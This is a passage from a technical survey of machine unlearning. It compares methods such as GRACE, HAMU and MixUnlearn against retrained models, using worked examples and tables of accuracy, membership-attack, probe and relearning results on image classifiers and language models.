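3. Count how often each retained image appears in these lists.
4. Treat the 10% of retained images with the highest counts as adjacent.

To illustrate the counting, suppose the features are positions on a line, three forgotten images are at 1.0, 1.8 and 5.6, and we select two neighbours for each.

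| Retained image | Position | Chosen by | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 and 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1 |
| E | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1 |

If the rule protects one image in five, it protects B. Image D is by far the closest to the forgotten image at 5.6, but it gets only one vote because no other forgotten image is nearby. E also gets one vote, although it is 3.4 away from the forgotten image whose list includes it. The rule therefore favours crowded regions, and distance makes no difference once an image is on a list. This suits a clustered forget set, such as aquarium fish, better than a scattered one.

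On CIFAR-100, the 500 forgotten images produce 10,000 votes, and the rule marks 4,950 retained images as adjacent. Only 2,000 retained images show fish, so most of the marked images show something else. Cheng and colleagues report that the results were still comparable to those with the label-based division. The method also tolerated mistakes in that division. When they moved a random 20% of the adjacent images to the remote set, training accuracy on the true adjacent images fell from 98.17% to 93.93%, and the model still classified none of the forgotten training images correctly.

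### Forgetting first and repairing afterwards

The unlearning has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original value. A multiplier strengthens this constraint when the remote loss rises, much as in SAUL. This stage does not use the adjacent examples, so the model may forget them completely.

The second stage trains on the adjacent examples to restore the model's performance on them. Before each step, it subtracts from their gradient any part along the forget gradient or the remote gradient. Like ROSU's shift, the resulting step leaves the forget and remote losses unchanged to first order.

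Even if the average loss on forgotten examples stays the same, the model can relearn some of them. Suppose two forgotten fish each have a loss of 4. Training on trout might lower one loss to 0.1 and raise the other to 7.9. The average is still 4, but the model now recognises one of the fish. Cheng and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the distribution of losses, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, they sort the losses from before training and those from after, subtract them pair by pair, and average the squared differences. Here the penalty is (3.9² + 3.9²)/2 = 15.21.

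The table compares the result with retraining. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| | Forgotten fish (training) | Other fish (test) | Other groups (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.99 | 80.00 | 85.33 |
| Retrained | 38.40 | 83.92 | 83.37 |
| ℓ₁-sparse | 55.93 | 82.42 | 84.64 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 54.75 | 75.42 |
| SalUn | 3.20 | 34.90 | 71.78 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 2.83 | 82.09 |
| Two-stage method | 0.00 | 78.17 | 81.10 |

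Among the methods that nearly eliminate correct answers on the forgotten fish, the two-stage method harms performance on the other fish far less than the rest. It took 14.2 minutes, against 70.1 for retraining. But its results aren't close to those of a retrained model. Averaged over the three columns, they differ by 15.5 points, compared with 6.8 for ℓ₁-sparse. The retrained model still puts 38% of the aquarium fish in the fish group because it has trained on trout and sharks. Cheng and colleagues aimed for the lowest possible accuracy on the forgotten fish, not a match with retraining.

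The Wasserstein penalty contributes to that distance. Without it, accuracy was 18.87% on the forgotten fish and 87.00% on the other fish in the test set, both closer to the retrained model's accuracy.

The two goals nearly coincide when the forgotten labels are wrong. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on toxic sentences about LGBTQ people that they had deliberately labelled harmless, then made it forget those sentences. The model called 85.06% of them harmless before unlearning and 11.95% after, compared with 8.58% for the retrained model. The unlearned model correctly labelled 88.88% of the harmless training sentences about the same group, about five percentage points fewer than the retrained model.

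### Selecting examples by their gradients

Sometimes there isn't even a forget set to start from. Somebody may have a few examples of a language model's unwanted output and a large, unsorted collection of training data. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, select a small forget set and a small retain set for this situation:

1. Average the gradients of the unwanted outputs. The result is the forget direction.
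2. Gather a pool of the training examples whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to that direction. The pool is four times the size of the intended forget set.
3. From the pool, select the forget set, a group of examples whose gradients add up to the forget direction as closely as possible.
4. Set the whole pool aside, and subtract from each remaining gradient its part along the forget direction.
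5. Sort the resulting gradients into 10 or 20 clusters. From each cluster, select ten examples that together best represent its average. These form the retain set.

Full gradients would take too much memory, so GRACE compresses each one to 65,536 numbers with random projections.

Step 3 uses non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which avoids picking near-duplicates. Suppose the forget direction is (1, 1) and the candidates are *a* = (1, 0.2), *b* = (0.9, 0.1) and *c* = (0.1, 1). Their cosine similarities to the forget direction are 0.83, 0.78 and 0.77, so a simple ranking would choose *a* and *b*, which are almost the same. Matching pursuit picks *a* first, then subtracts the forget direction's projection onto *a*, which leaves a remainder of roughly (−0.15, 0.77). Only *c* points in a similar direction to this remainder, so the procedure picks it next.

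The subtraction in step 4 ignores an example's similarity to the forget set instead of penalising it. If the forget direction is (1, 0), the gradients (5, 1) and (0, 1) both become (0, 1), so step 5 treats them the same. The unlearning method later trains on the whole example with its full gradient. Bushipaka and colleagues write that the subtraction excludes content related to the forget set by construction, but it is setting the pool aside that keeps the closest examples out of the retain set.

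GRACE was tested on two collections. One contains 100 questions about the Harry Potter books among about 15,000 general instructions, and the other contains 200 questions about hazardous biology among 20,000 medical ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 82% of the hazardous biology questions, compared with 62% for RASLIK, an earlier method that ranks examples by gradient similarity, and 56% for text-similarity search. For Harry Potter, GRACE found 47%, RASLIK 29% and text search 48%. More than half of the examples GRACE selected from this collection were therefore unrelated to Harry Potter, and the unlearning method would try to erase them too.

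Four unlearning methods then used the selected sets on Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B. GRACE gave the best score for remaining usefulness in six of the eight combinations of method and model. Its advantage was largest with plain descent-ascent on Llama, where it scored 0.46, compared with 0.30 for RASLIK and 0.21 for text search. With RMU, it scored 0.265 and the other two scored 0.255. The original Llama models scored about 0.68, so even the best selection left a lot of damage. The experiments didn't include a retrained model, so they don't show which selection comes closest to retraining.

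### Should the retained subset include close neighbours?

Cheng and colleagues train on the closest retained examples in a separate stage, while GRACE sets them aside. Both choices can seem reasonable. In the trout example, leaving the trout out of the batch exposes it to damage, but training on it reverses much of the forgetting.

A compromise is to subtract the part of the trout's gradient that lies along the forget direction, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0). A step against this gradient lowers the damage to the trout from 0.08 to about 0.04 and leaves the forgetting at 0.10. Cheng and colleagues do this during training, in the second stage of their method. GRACE makes the same subtraction only when it selects examples, so its updates don't have this protection.

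Cheng and colleagues tried protecting the other fish from the start by including them in the first stage's constraint. After that stage alone, training accuracy was 98.30% on the other fish and 7.13% on the forgotten ones, compared with 0.10% and zero without the protection. They count the 7.13% as impaired forgetting, although the retrained model scores 38.40% on the forgotten fish. The published table has the row labels the other way round, but the paper's text supports this reading, and a constraint that protects the other fish is very unlikely to have caused the near-zero accuracy on them.

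The evidence from *GRACE* supports the same conclusion. When the researchers left out the subtraction and used an unlearning method called SimNPO, usefulness rose from 0.57 to 0.58 on biology and from 0.48 to 0.49 on Harry Potter. The forgetting score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter. These results are consistent with the trout example, but the effects are small.

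Choosing the examples least similar to the unwanted output, as RASLIK does for its retain set, isn't a good alternative. Keeping RASLIK's forget set but using GRACE's retain set raised usefulness from 0.48 to 0.55 on biology and from 0.44 to 0.45 on Harry Potter. Retained examples seem to protect usefulness best when they cover the data broadly.

On balance, these results favour including close neighbours, provided that training on them doesn't restore what the update should remove. Any restoration should be judged against the retrained model. If that model still has 38% accuracy on the forgotten fish, an update that pushes accuracy below 38% removes too much, and including neighbours can help correct this.

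### Pairing forgotten and retained examples

Once the subset is fixed, training still requires a rule for which retained examples to combine with which forgotten ones. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) compares common ways of doing this for language models. Its forget set has 98 questions about 20 little-known people, such as the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. The 1,801 retained questions include 364 about "direct neighbours", such as Florence, where Varchi was born, and 1,144 about "indirect neighbours", such as other Italian historians. The remaining 293 are about well-known people.

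One-to-one pairing uses only 98 retained questions in each pass, one for every forgotten question. Cyclic pairing uses all 1,801 retained questions and repeats the forgotten ones as needed, so a question about Varchi may share an update with one about an unrelated person. Entity-matched pairing also uses all 1,801, but pairs questions about Varchi only with questions about his own neighbours. The general questions get random partners.

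In each cell below, the first number is a forgetting score and the second measures how well the model answers test questions about other subjects. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer it should forget. The two rows for a single type of neighbour use cyclic pairing and include the general questions.

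| | Descent-ascent | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours only | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Indirect neighbours only | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| All, one-to-one at random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| All, cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| All, entity-matched | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that one-to-one pairing is ineffective, but in their comparison it processes only 392 pairs in four passes, while each of the other two schemes processes 7,204. When they extended one-to-one pairing with DPO to 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, it scored 0.79 and 0.78, with better forgetting than cyclic pairing and only slightly lower retention. A lack of updates therefore probably explains most of one-to-one pairing's apparent weakness.

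Cyclic and entity-matched pairing process the same number of pairs, so that comparison is fairer. Entity matching clearly improved forgetting with DPO and improved it very slightly with NPO. With descent-ascent, the model preserved more but forgot less. Bushipaka and colleagues' explanation is that related pairs give less variable gradients, but they didn't measure this.

Using only direct neighbours, the closer type, as retained data preserved less than using only indirect neighbours with all three methods, especially descent-ascent. Closeness may not be the reason, because the direct set is also much smaller, with 657 questions instead of 1,437 when the general questions are included. The full set, which contains both types, did about as well as indirect neighbours alone or slightly better.

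Like the GRACE experiments, this study has no retrained reference and treats more forgetting as better. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on the questions it was to forget, so they could easily have made a partial reference by fine-tuning another copy without those questions and measuring its forgetting score. That copy might still know some of the answers from its original training on web text, but its score would show how much forgetting is needed to undo the fine-tuning on those questions.

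### How many retained examples are enough?

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of using more retained data, but only in one part of its method. The goal is to make a ResNet-18 forget a random 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The method scores each weight by its size times its gradient, once on the forget set and once on retained images. It then picks neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retained images, covering up to 30% of all weights. It resets those weights to random values and retrains only them on the retain set.

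The "difference" version subtracts the retained score from the forget score, and the "ratio" version divides the forget score by the retained score. The researchers computed the retained score from either 5,000 or all 35,000 retained images. They also collected 4,575 "similar" retained images, each the nearest image of the same class to a forgotten image, to look for damage to close neighbours.

The table shows the retrained model's result minus the unlearned model's, in percentage points. The average gap is calculated from the published differences, excluding the column for similar images.

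| | Test | Retained | Forgotten | Membership | Average gap | Similar retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score only | 2.58 | 0.49 | 2.70 | 5.48 | 2.81 | 0.31 |
| Difference, 5,000 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 4.98 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Difference, 35,000 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 4.16 | 1.69 | 0.11 |
| Ratio, 5,000 | −1.16 | 0.01 | −3.86 | −0.34 | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| Ratio, 35,000 | −1.34 | 0.02 | −3.74 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 0.00 |

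Only the ratio version with all 35,000 images matched the retrained model exactly on the similar images, but it classified 3.74 percentage points more of the forgotten images correctly than the retrained model did. The difference version had smaller accuracy gaps with 5,000 images than with 35,000, but a larger membership gap and slightly less similar output probabilities. Using more images to score the weights therefore brought no consistent benefit.

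The differences on the similar images are tiny. A gap of 0.04 points is about two images out of 4,575, and 0.11 points is about five. Even when the scoring didn't use the retained data, the gap was only 14 images. The gaps are probably small partly because every version then retrained on all 35,000 retained images, including the neighbours. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a method would do with only 5,000 retained images in total.

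The reference model also complicates the comparison because it trained for 35 passes, while the original trained for 50. Its test accuracy was 85.91%, against 89.87% for the original. Removing an eighth of the data shouldn't lower accuracy by four points, so some of that drop probably comes from the shorter training. The ratio version has the smallest average gap in the table, though Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues dismiss it because it forgets too little, and it might look better or worse against a properly trained reference. The time saved was also modest. The difference version took just under three minutes, and retraining took less than five.

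The number of retained examples in each batch is a separate question. Small batches caused problems for ROSU in random forgetting, but Chen and colleagues describe their own method, HAMU, as "relatively robust to batch size". HAMU, short for hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning, looks for the short step that lowers the retain loss most while raising the forget loss by a chosen amount. It decides what to do from the coupling between the two batch gradients. With their usual settings and gradients of length 1, it works like this:

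- If the coupling is −0.5 or lower, an ordinary training step on the retained batch raises the forget loss enough, so HAMU takes that step.
- If the coupling is between −0.5 and about 0.87, HAMU combines the two gradients.
- If the coupling is higher, no short step can forget enough without harming the retained batch, and HAMU stops.

Some sensitivity to the retained batch seems unavoidable, because a batch full of close neighbours of the forget data would raise the coupling, and a batch without any would hide the conflict. Chen and colleagues tested the role of similarity by taking a forget set from one CIFAR-10 class and replacing a growing share of its images with random ones from the rest of the data. The measured conflict rose almost in proportion to that share. When the forget set was fully random, the version of HAMU that enforces forgetting harmed performance on the retained data,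 and the version that enforces retention failed to forget. They judge success by how far the forget loss rises and the retain loss falls, so robustness to batch size doesn't mean that the model stays close to a retrained one.

### Generating hard examples

An unlearning method can create vulnerable examples instead of searching the retain set for them. *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* (Peng, Tang and Yang, 2025) blends forgotten images with retained ones. If a model should forget airplanes, an image that is part airplane and part bird lies in the region where forgetting airplanes is most likely to harm the model's recognition of birds. Ordinary mixup, a standard training technique, averages the two images pixel by pixel. In MixUnlearn, the paper's method, a small network called the generator sets how much of each image to use at every point. The generator is trained to produce blends on which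 the model reveals knowledge it should forget and loses knowledge it should keep.

Let *m* be a blend of a forgotten image *x* and a retained image *z*, with λ the share of the forgotten one. *S*(*m*, *x*) is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's output for *m* and the label of *x*, so it is zero when the two agree perfectly. *S*(*m*, *z*) does the same for the retained label. For each blend, the model minimises

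exp[(1 − λ) *S*(*m*, *z*)] / Σ exp[λ *S*(*m*, *x*)/τ],

where the sum runs over the forgotten images in the batch and τ is a setting that controls the strength of the forgetting part. With a single forgotten image, this is equivalent to minimising

(1 − λ) *S*(*m*, *z*) − λ *S*(*m*, *x*)/τ.

The generator has the opposite goal and tries to make this value as large as possible.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and the model assigns a blend a probability of 0.6 for "airplane" and 0.4 for "bird". The distance is 0.17 to "airplane" and 0.45 to "bird", so the value is 0.14, which is good for the generator. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the distances become 0.89 and 0.01, and the value drops to −0.44.

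The model also trains on unblended images, with a similar loss that pulls its outputs towards the labels of retained images and away from those of forgotten images. The generator has 66,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18. Peng and colleagues update the generator once for every four updates of the model. If labels are missing, the original model's predictions can replace them.

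In class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10, MixUnlearn nearly matched retraining. Test accuracy on the remaining classes was 87.10%, compared with 86.80% for the retrained model, and both models had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. A membership attack had a success rate of 68.30% on the unlearned model and 67.98% on the retrained one.

Peng and colleagues also removed 40% of the training images from five of the ten classes. The next table shows the results, with average gaps calculated from the published means. LAF+R is an earlier method that alters the model's internal features and then repairs the model with one pass of ordinary training.

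| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 84.15 | 77.85 | 86.99 | 57.42 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 29.05 | 0.32 | 23.89 | 56.01 | 49.29 |
| LAF+R | 79.20 | 79.20 | 84.88 | 57.84 | 2.21 |
| MixUnlearn | 82.01 | 76.97 | 85.99 | 57.45 | 1.01 |
| MixUnlearn without labels | 79.18 | 78.48 | 84.82 | 57.29 | 1.98 |

Unlearning may be unusually easy on these models. The retrained model classifies only 84% of its training images correctly, while the retrained ResNet-18 models in most other studies reach almost 100%. A model that fits its training data this poorly has probably memorised less of it. SCRUB's collapse also suggests that the older methods weren't well tuned, since SCRUB hardly changed the model in other CIFAR-10 tests.

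To measure what the generator adds, Peng and colleagues compared its blends with ordinary mixup and with no blends. In class-wise forgetting without labels, using no blends left test accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes 4.65 points below that of retraining. The gap was 1.38 points with ordinary mixup and 0.48 points with the generator. On SVHN, the gaps were 2.52, 1.46 and 0.80 points, in the same order. Blending therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the adversarial generator adds less than a point.

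## Do small gaps to retraining survive stronger tests?

MixUnlearn, ROSU, SG-Unlearn and AMUN all came within a few points of retraining in the papers that introduced them. Those papers' tests usually use unaltered images and a forget set chosen at random or by class, and they measure only the model's outputs right after unlearning. Stronger tests change one or more of these conditions. The retrained model's result is important in all of them because it often isn't the best-looking one.

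### Which forget sets are hard?

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, search for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn. Every training image gets a selection score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to the intended size of the forget set. The search alternates between two levels:

1. At the lower level, train a network for ten passes. Raise the loss on images with high scores and lower it on the others.
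2. At the upper level, raise the scores of images on which this network still has a low loss, and reduce the other scores.

After about 20 rounds, the images with the highest scores form the "worst-case" forget set. In principle, the upper level should also account for how changing the scores would alter the trained network, but this takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient at the lower level. A tiny change in the scores almost never flips a sign, so they can treat the network as fixed.

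The experiments covered nine methods on ResNet-18, with 10% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set. The membership score is the share of forgotten images that the attack labels as non-members.

| | Average gap, random set | Average gap, worst-case set | Forget accuracy, worst-case set | Membership score, worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
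| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | 99.99 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 100.00 | 0.02 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 99.04 | 96.43 |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 98.07 | 96.70 |
| Boundary Shrink | 6.84 | 37.22 | 70.25 | 74.88 |

The search found images so typical that the retrained model learns to recognise them all from the rest of the data, without training on them. Fan and colleagues interpret this perfect accuracy as a sign that the images' influence is hard to remove, but the retrained model has no such influence to remove. Measured against retraining, these are the easiest images to unlearn, because the original model already treats them almost as the retrained model does. This is why CF-k, which only fine-tunes the network's last layers on the retain set, has a gap of just 0.08 despite barely changing the model. In random forgetting, it left accuracy on the forgotten images at 99.98%.

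The worst-case sets expose a serious weakness in relabelling. SalUn's model still labels 99% of the images correctly, but the attack classifies 96% of them as non-members, compared with none for the retrained model. SalUn leaves the model with low confidence on images that any normally trained model would label with high confidence. An attacker could look for this low confidence to find the forgotten images.

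*MUBox* (2025) concludes that all the methods it tested fail at worst-case forgetting. But the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set was also 3% higher in that case than in ordinary forgetting, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a method failed.

In the same year as the worst-case search, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, defined difficulty by the distance from retraining. Their "tug-of-war" score is

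ToW = (1 − |FAᵤ − FAᵣ|) · (1 − |RAᵤ − RAᵣ|) · (1 − |TAᵤ − TAᵣ|),

with accuracies written as fractions. A perfect match scores 1, and differences of five, one and one percentage points score 0.93.

Three forget sets of 3,000 images each were chosen by memorisation score: the lowest scores, those closest to 0.5, and the highest. Most methods came closest to retraining on the least memorised images, where even the original model did well. Random relabelling and SalUn did better on strongly memorised images, because they lower accuracy whether or not retraining would.

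The other factor was entanglement, which compares the spread within the forget and retain sets with the distance between their centres in the network's feature space. Every method did worse when the sets were more entangled, and relabelling declined the most. Training on a wrong label for one image probably also shifts the network's predictions for nearby retained images towards that label.

Most training images are barely memorised, so a random forget set contains few of the highly memorised images, for which unlearning must change the model most. A method can fail on those few and still have a good average over the set. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the forget set by memorisation and unlearn the parts one after another. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.849 when applied to the whole set at once, 0.937 when applied to three parts in order of increasing memorisation, and 0.712 when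 applied to three random parts. The best combination scored 0.965. It made no change to the model for the least memorised part, fine-tuned for the middle part and used SalUn for the last. The order also affected privacy. SalUn's membership gap was 3.1 points when the most memorised part came last and 22.1 points when it came first.

Later papers still use "hard" in both senses. *LoReUn* (2025) finds that the examples a method fails to forget tend to have a low loss, which is consistent with the worst-case search selecting typical images. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) measures difficulty by the number of steps needed to approach retraining. It gives each example a "privacy loss", calculated from the size of its gradients during training. For fine-tuning with added noise, it proves that the number of steps need only be proportional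 to the logarithm of this loss, so a tenfold increase in the loss raises this bound by a fixed number of steps.

In their experiments, privacy losses also predicted difficulty for ordinary fine-tuning and identified harder groups of examples than earlier measures did. One test measured the loss barrier, which is roughly how far the loss rises along a straight line between two models' weights. Fine-tuning reduced the barrier to about its baseline level, so at least one simple method passed a demanding test. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) predicts difficulty from the model's internal circuits before unlearning begins. Across five methods, unlearning effectiveness fell by 14.1 points on forget sets predicted to be hard and rose by 3.3 points on those predicted to be easy.

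### Slightly altered images

A model may treat a forgotten image as a retrained model would, but behave differently on nearby versions of it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call one such difference residual knowledge. For a forgotten image *x* with label *y*, they add random noise of limited size τ and compute

*r*(*x*) = Pr[unlearned model answers *y*] / Pr[retrained model answers *y*].

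If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies of a forget-set example and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. An average ratio above 1 across the forget set indicates residual knowledge.

The retrained model scores exactly 1 because the measure compares it with itself. Two separately retrained models would usually score above 1. Suppose one recognises 90 noisy copies of the first image and 45 of the second, and the other recognises 45 and 90. The ratios of their counts are 2 and 0.5, so the average is 1.25 whichever model is in the numerator. A value slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence without knowing how much retrained models differ from each other.

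In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 had to forget half of one CIFAR-10 class. Fine-tuning and CF-k left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent produced ratios below 1 even without noise, which means the model had forgotten too much. NegGrad+ and SCRUB stayed closer to 1. With noise of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge.

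Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement is inevitable, even for a method with a proven (ε, δ) guarantee. Their theorem assumes that the unlearned and retrained models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like photographs. The probability it guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is 21% for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 and shrinks to zero with δ. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong when δ is very small.

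The proposed remedy, RURK, is a form of descent-ascent. It searches around each forgotten image for altered copies that the model still classifies correctly, then raises the loss on those copies while training on the retain set as usual. The experiments didn't include AMUN, so it is unclear how much residual knowledge AMUN leaves. AMUN also trains on altered copies, but it reinforces the model's wrong answers to them.

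RURK's average gap was 2.65, almost the same as NegGrad+'s 2.71, and it left less residual knowledge at larger noise levels. However, its accuracy on the forgotten images fell too far, to 85.37%, compared with 90.53% for the retrained model. RURK is designed only to keep the ratio from exceeding 1, because a company without a retrained model can't tell when the ratio has fallen too low.

### Features inside the network

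Class-wise forgetting often brings accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the network's internal features may still separate that class from the others. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) test this with a linear probe in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They freeze the network, replace its last layer and train only the new layer on all classes, including the forgotten ones. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes in per cent.

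| | Own answers, CIFAR-10, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-10, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-100, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 30.36 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 56.52 |
| Random relabelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 57.82 |
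| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 54.68 |

The retrained model's features also separate the forgotten class well, although the model never trained on that class. Features that distinguish trucks from ships are useful for automobiles too. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily come from the forgotten data.

The difference from retraining is still large in several cases. On one CIFAR-10 class, SalUn is 15 points above the retrained model and NegGrad+ is 10 points below it, even though the models' own answers are 0% accurate for every method in the table. With 20 forgotten classes on Tiny-ImageNet, all four methods are 24 to 27 points above the retrained model. The difference also depends on the probe. Habbati and colleagues found a much larger one for SalUn on CIFAR-10 with their own recovery test.

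Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the last layer. In a fully trained classifier, each class has a weight vector in this layer that points towards the average feature of its images. After unlearning, this remains true for every class except the forgotten one. When they applied existing methods to the last layer alone, accuracy on forgotten and retained classes was about as good as when they updated the whole network. Those two accuracies therefore can't show whether the earlier layers have changed.

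Their remedy fixes each class's weight vector at that class's average feature, so the model can forget a class only by changing its features. They count much lower probe accuracy on the forgotten class as success. When the forgotten class is a single CIFAR-100 class, lowering probe accuracy can make the model less like a retrained one, because the retrained model has higher probe accuracy on that class than the original model does.

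Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compare the features themselves. They run groups of 20 models on the same images and extract the main patterns of variation in the features. Similar patterns from different models count as one feature, with a strength *w* that reflects how much of the variation it accounts for. For each feature *t* of the retrained models, they find the best match in the unlearned models and set a penalty *d*, which is 0 for a good match and 1 for no match at all. The discrepancy is

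*D* = √(Σ *w*ₜ²*d*ₜ²) / √(Σ *w*ₜ²).

With one feature of strength 4 and penalty 0, and another of strength 3 and penalty 0.8, *D* is 2.4/5, or 0.48.

The researchers trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of the 100 classes, one from each broad group. To check whether missing features matter later, they froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise the flowers in a separate dataset, Flowers-102.

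| | Missing features (*D*) | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Most of the eight methods tested did well on standard scores, but none had features closer to the retrained model's than the original model did. AMUN, which had the smallest average gaps in its inventors' tests, lost 12 points on flowers. Some of this loss may come from the extra training rather than the forgetting, since fine-tuning on the retain set alone lost almost 11 points.

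The link between missing features and lost accuracy isn't perfect, as NegGrad+ shows, but an experiment by Dolgova and colleagues supports it. When they added the missing features from the retrained network to SalUn's network, SalUn's network recovered most of its lost accuracy on datasets of flowers and pets. Adding random features did not have the same effect.

They also prove that two models can give identical answers and then diverge after a single training step. If the step changes only the last layer, training on one image shifts the prediction for another in proportion to the dot product of their features. If that product is 0.9 in the retrained model and 0.1 in the unlearned one, the same step shifts the prediction nine times as much in the retrained model.

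Unlearning even a tiny share of the data can require a model to learn a new feature, as a constructed example shows. In this example, a simple shortcut predicts the label in all the data, while a second feature agrees with the label on the retained data and contradicts it on the forgotten data. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the second feature's signal is 0.01 on retained examples and −0.99 on forgotten ones, so it averages zero over the whole dataset. The original model learns only the shortcut, while the retrained model comes to rely mainly on the second feature. Random relabelling never produces this switch, even when combined with fine-tuning. Gradient ascent eventually does, but it can take almost as long as retraining. The example is artificial, since the forgotten points are just extreme enough to cancel the second feature's signal in the full dataset.

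### Speed of relearning

If a model still holds traces of the forgotten data, it should relearn that data faster than a retrained model does. Hsu and colleagues counted how many passes of fine-tuning it took for the loss on the forget set to come within 5% of the original model's loss. These are their results for half of a CIFAR-10 class, next to the average gaps:

| | Average gap | Passes to relearn |
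|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 17.33 |
| RURK | 2.65 | more than 30 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 4.84 | more than 30 |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 6.27 | 20.67 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.22 | 0.20 |

RURK and NegGrad+ have almost the same average gap to the retrained model, but RURK relearns the forgotten images much more slowly than that model and NegGrad+ much faster. Fine-tuning with noise comes closest to the retrained model's speed, though its relearning time had a standard deviation of 14.61 passes over three runs. The relearning target depends on the original model's loss on the forgotten images. The original model classified them all correctly and probably had almost no loss, so a model could recognise every image again long before it met the target. On a much smaller dataset, however, RURK relearned faster than the retrained model, taking 2 passes compared with 3.33.

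*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures relearning delay by adding up the excess loss over all relearning steps instead of counting steps to a threshold. Excess losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 give a delay of 3.5, while 2, 0.2, 0 and 0 give 2.2. The paper's unlearning method combines gradient ascent with repeatedly blending the weights with fresh random ones, and it is designed to make the delay as long as possible. To match retraining, the target would have to be the retrained model's delay instead. A very high forget loss also lengthens the delay, so a badly damaged model can score well.

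On Tiny-ImageNet, with a random 30% of the images forgotten, the version with random weights had an average gap to retraining of 2.4 points, against 5.0 for fine-tuning. In an image generator made to forget nudity, however, adding the random weights shortened the delay slightly.

Retrained models can also learn a forgotten class quickly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests ten classes one at a time with an existing relearning attack. The attack raised the retrained model's accuracy on the missing class from zero to between 39% and 86%, averaging 69.9%. A model unlearned by fine-tuning averaged 59.4% after the same attack, which is lower than the retrained model's average, so this figure alone doesn't show that fine-tuning left most of the class in the model.

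### Attacks on single examples

A membership attack with 51% average accuracy on 5,000 images could still identify 100 of them with certainty and do no better than chance on the rest. Per-example attacks are designed to find such cases. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes the main one, LiRA, and its adaptation to unlearning by Hayes and colleagues, usually called U-LiRA.

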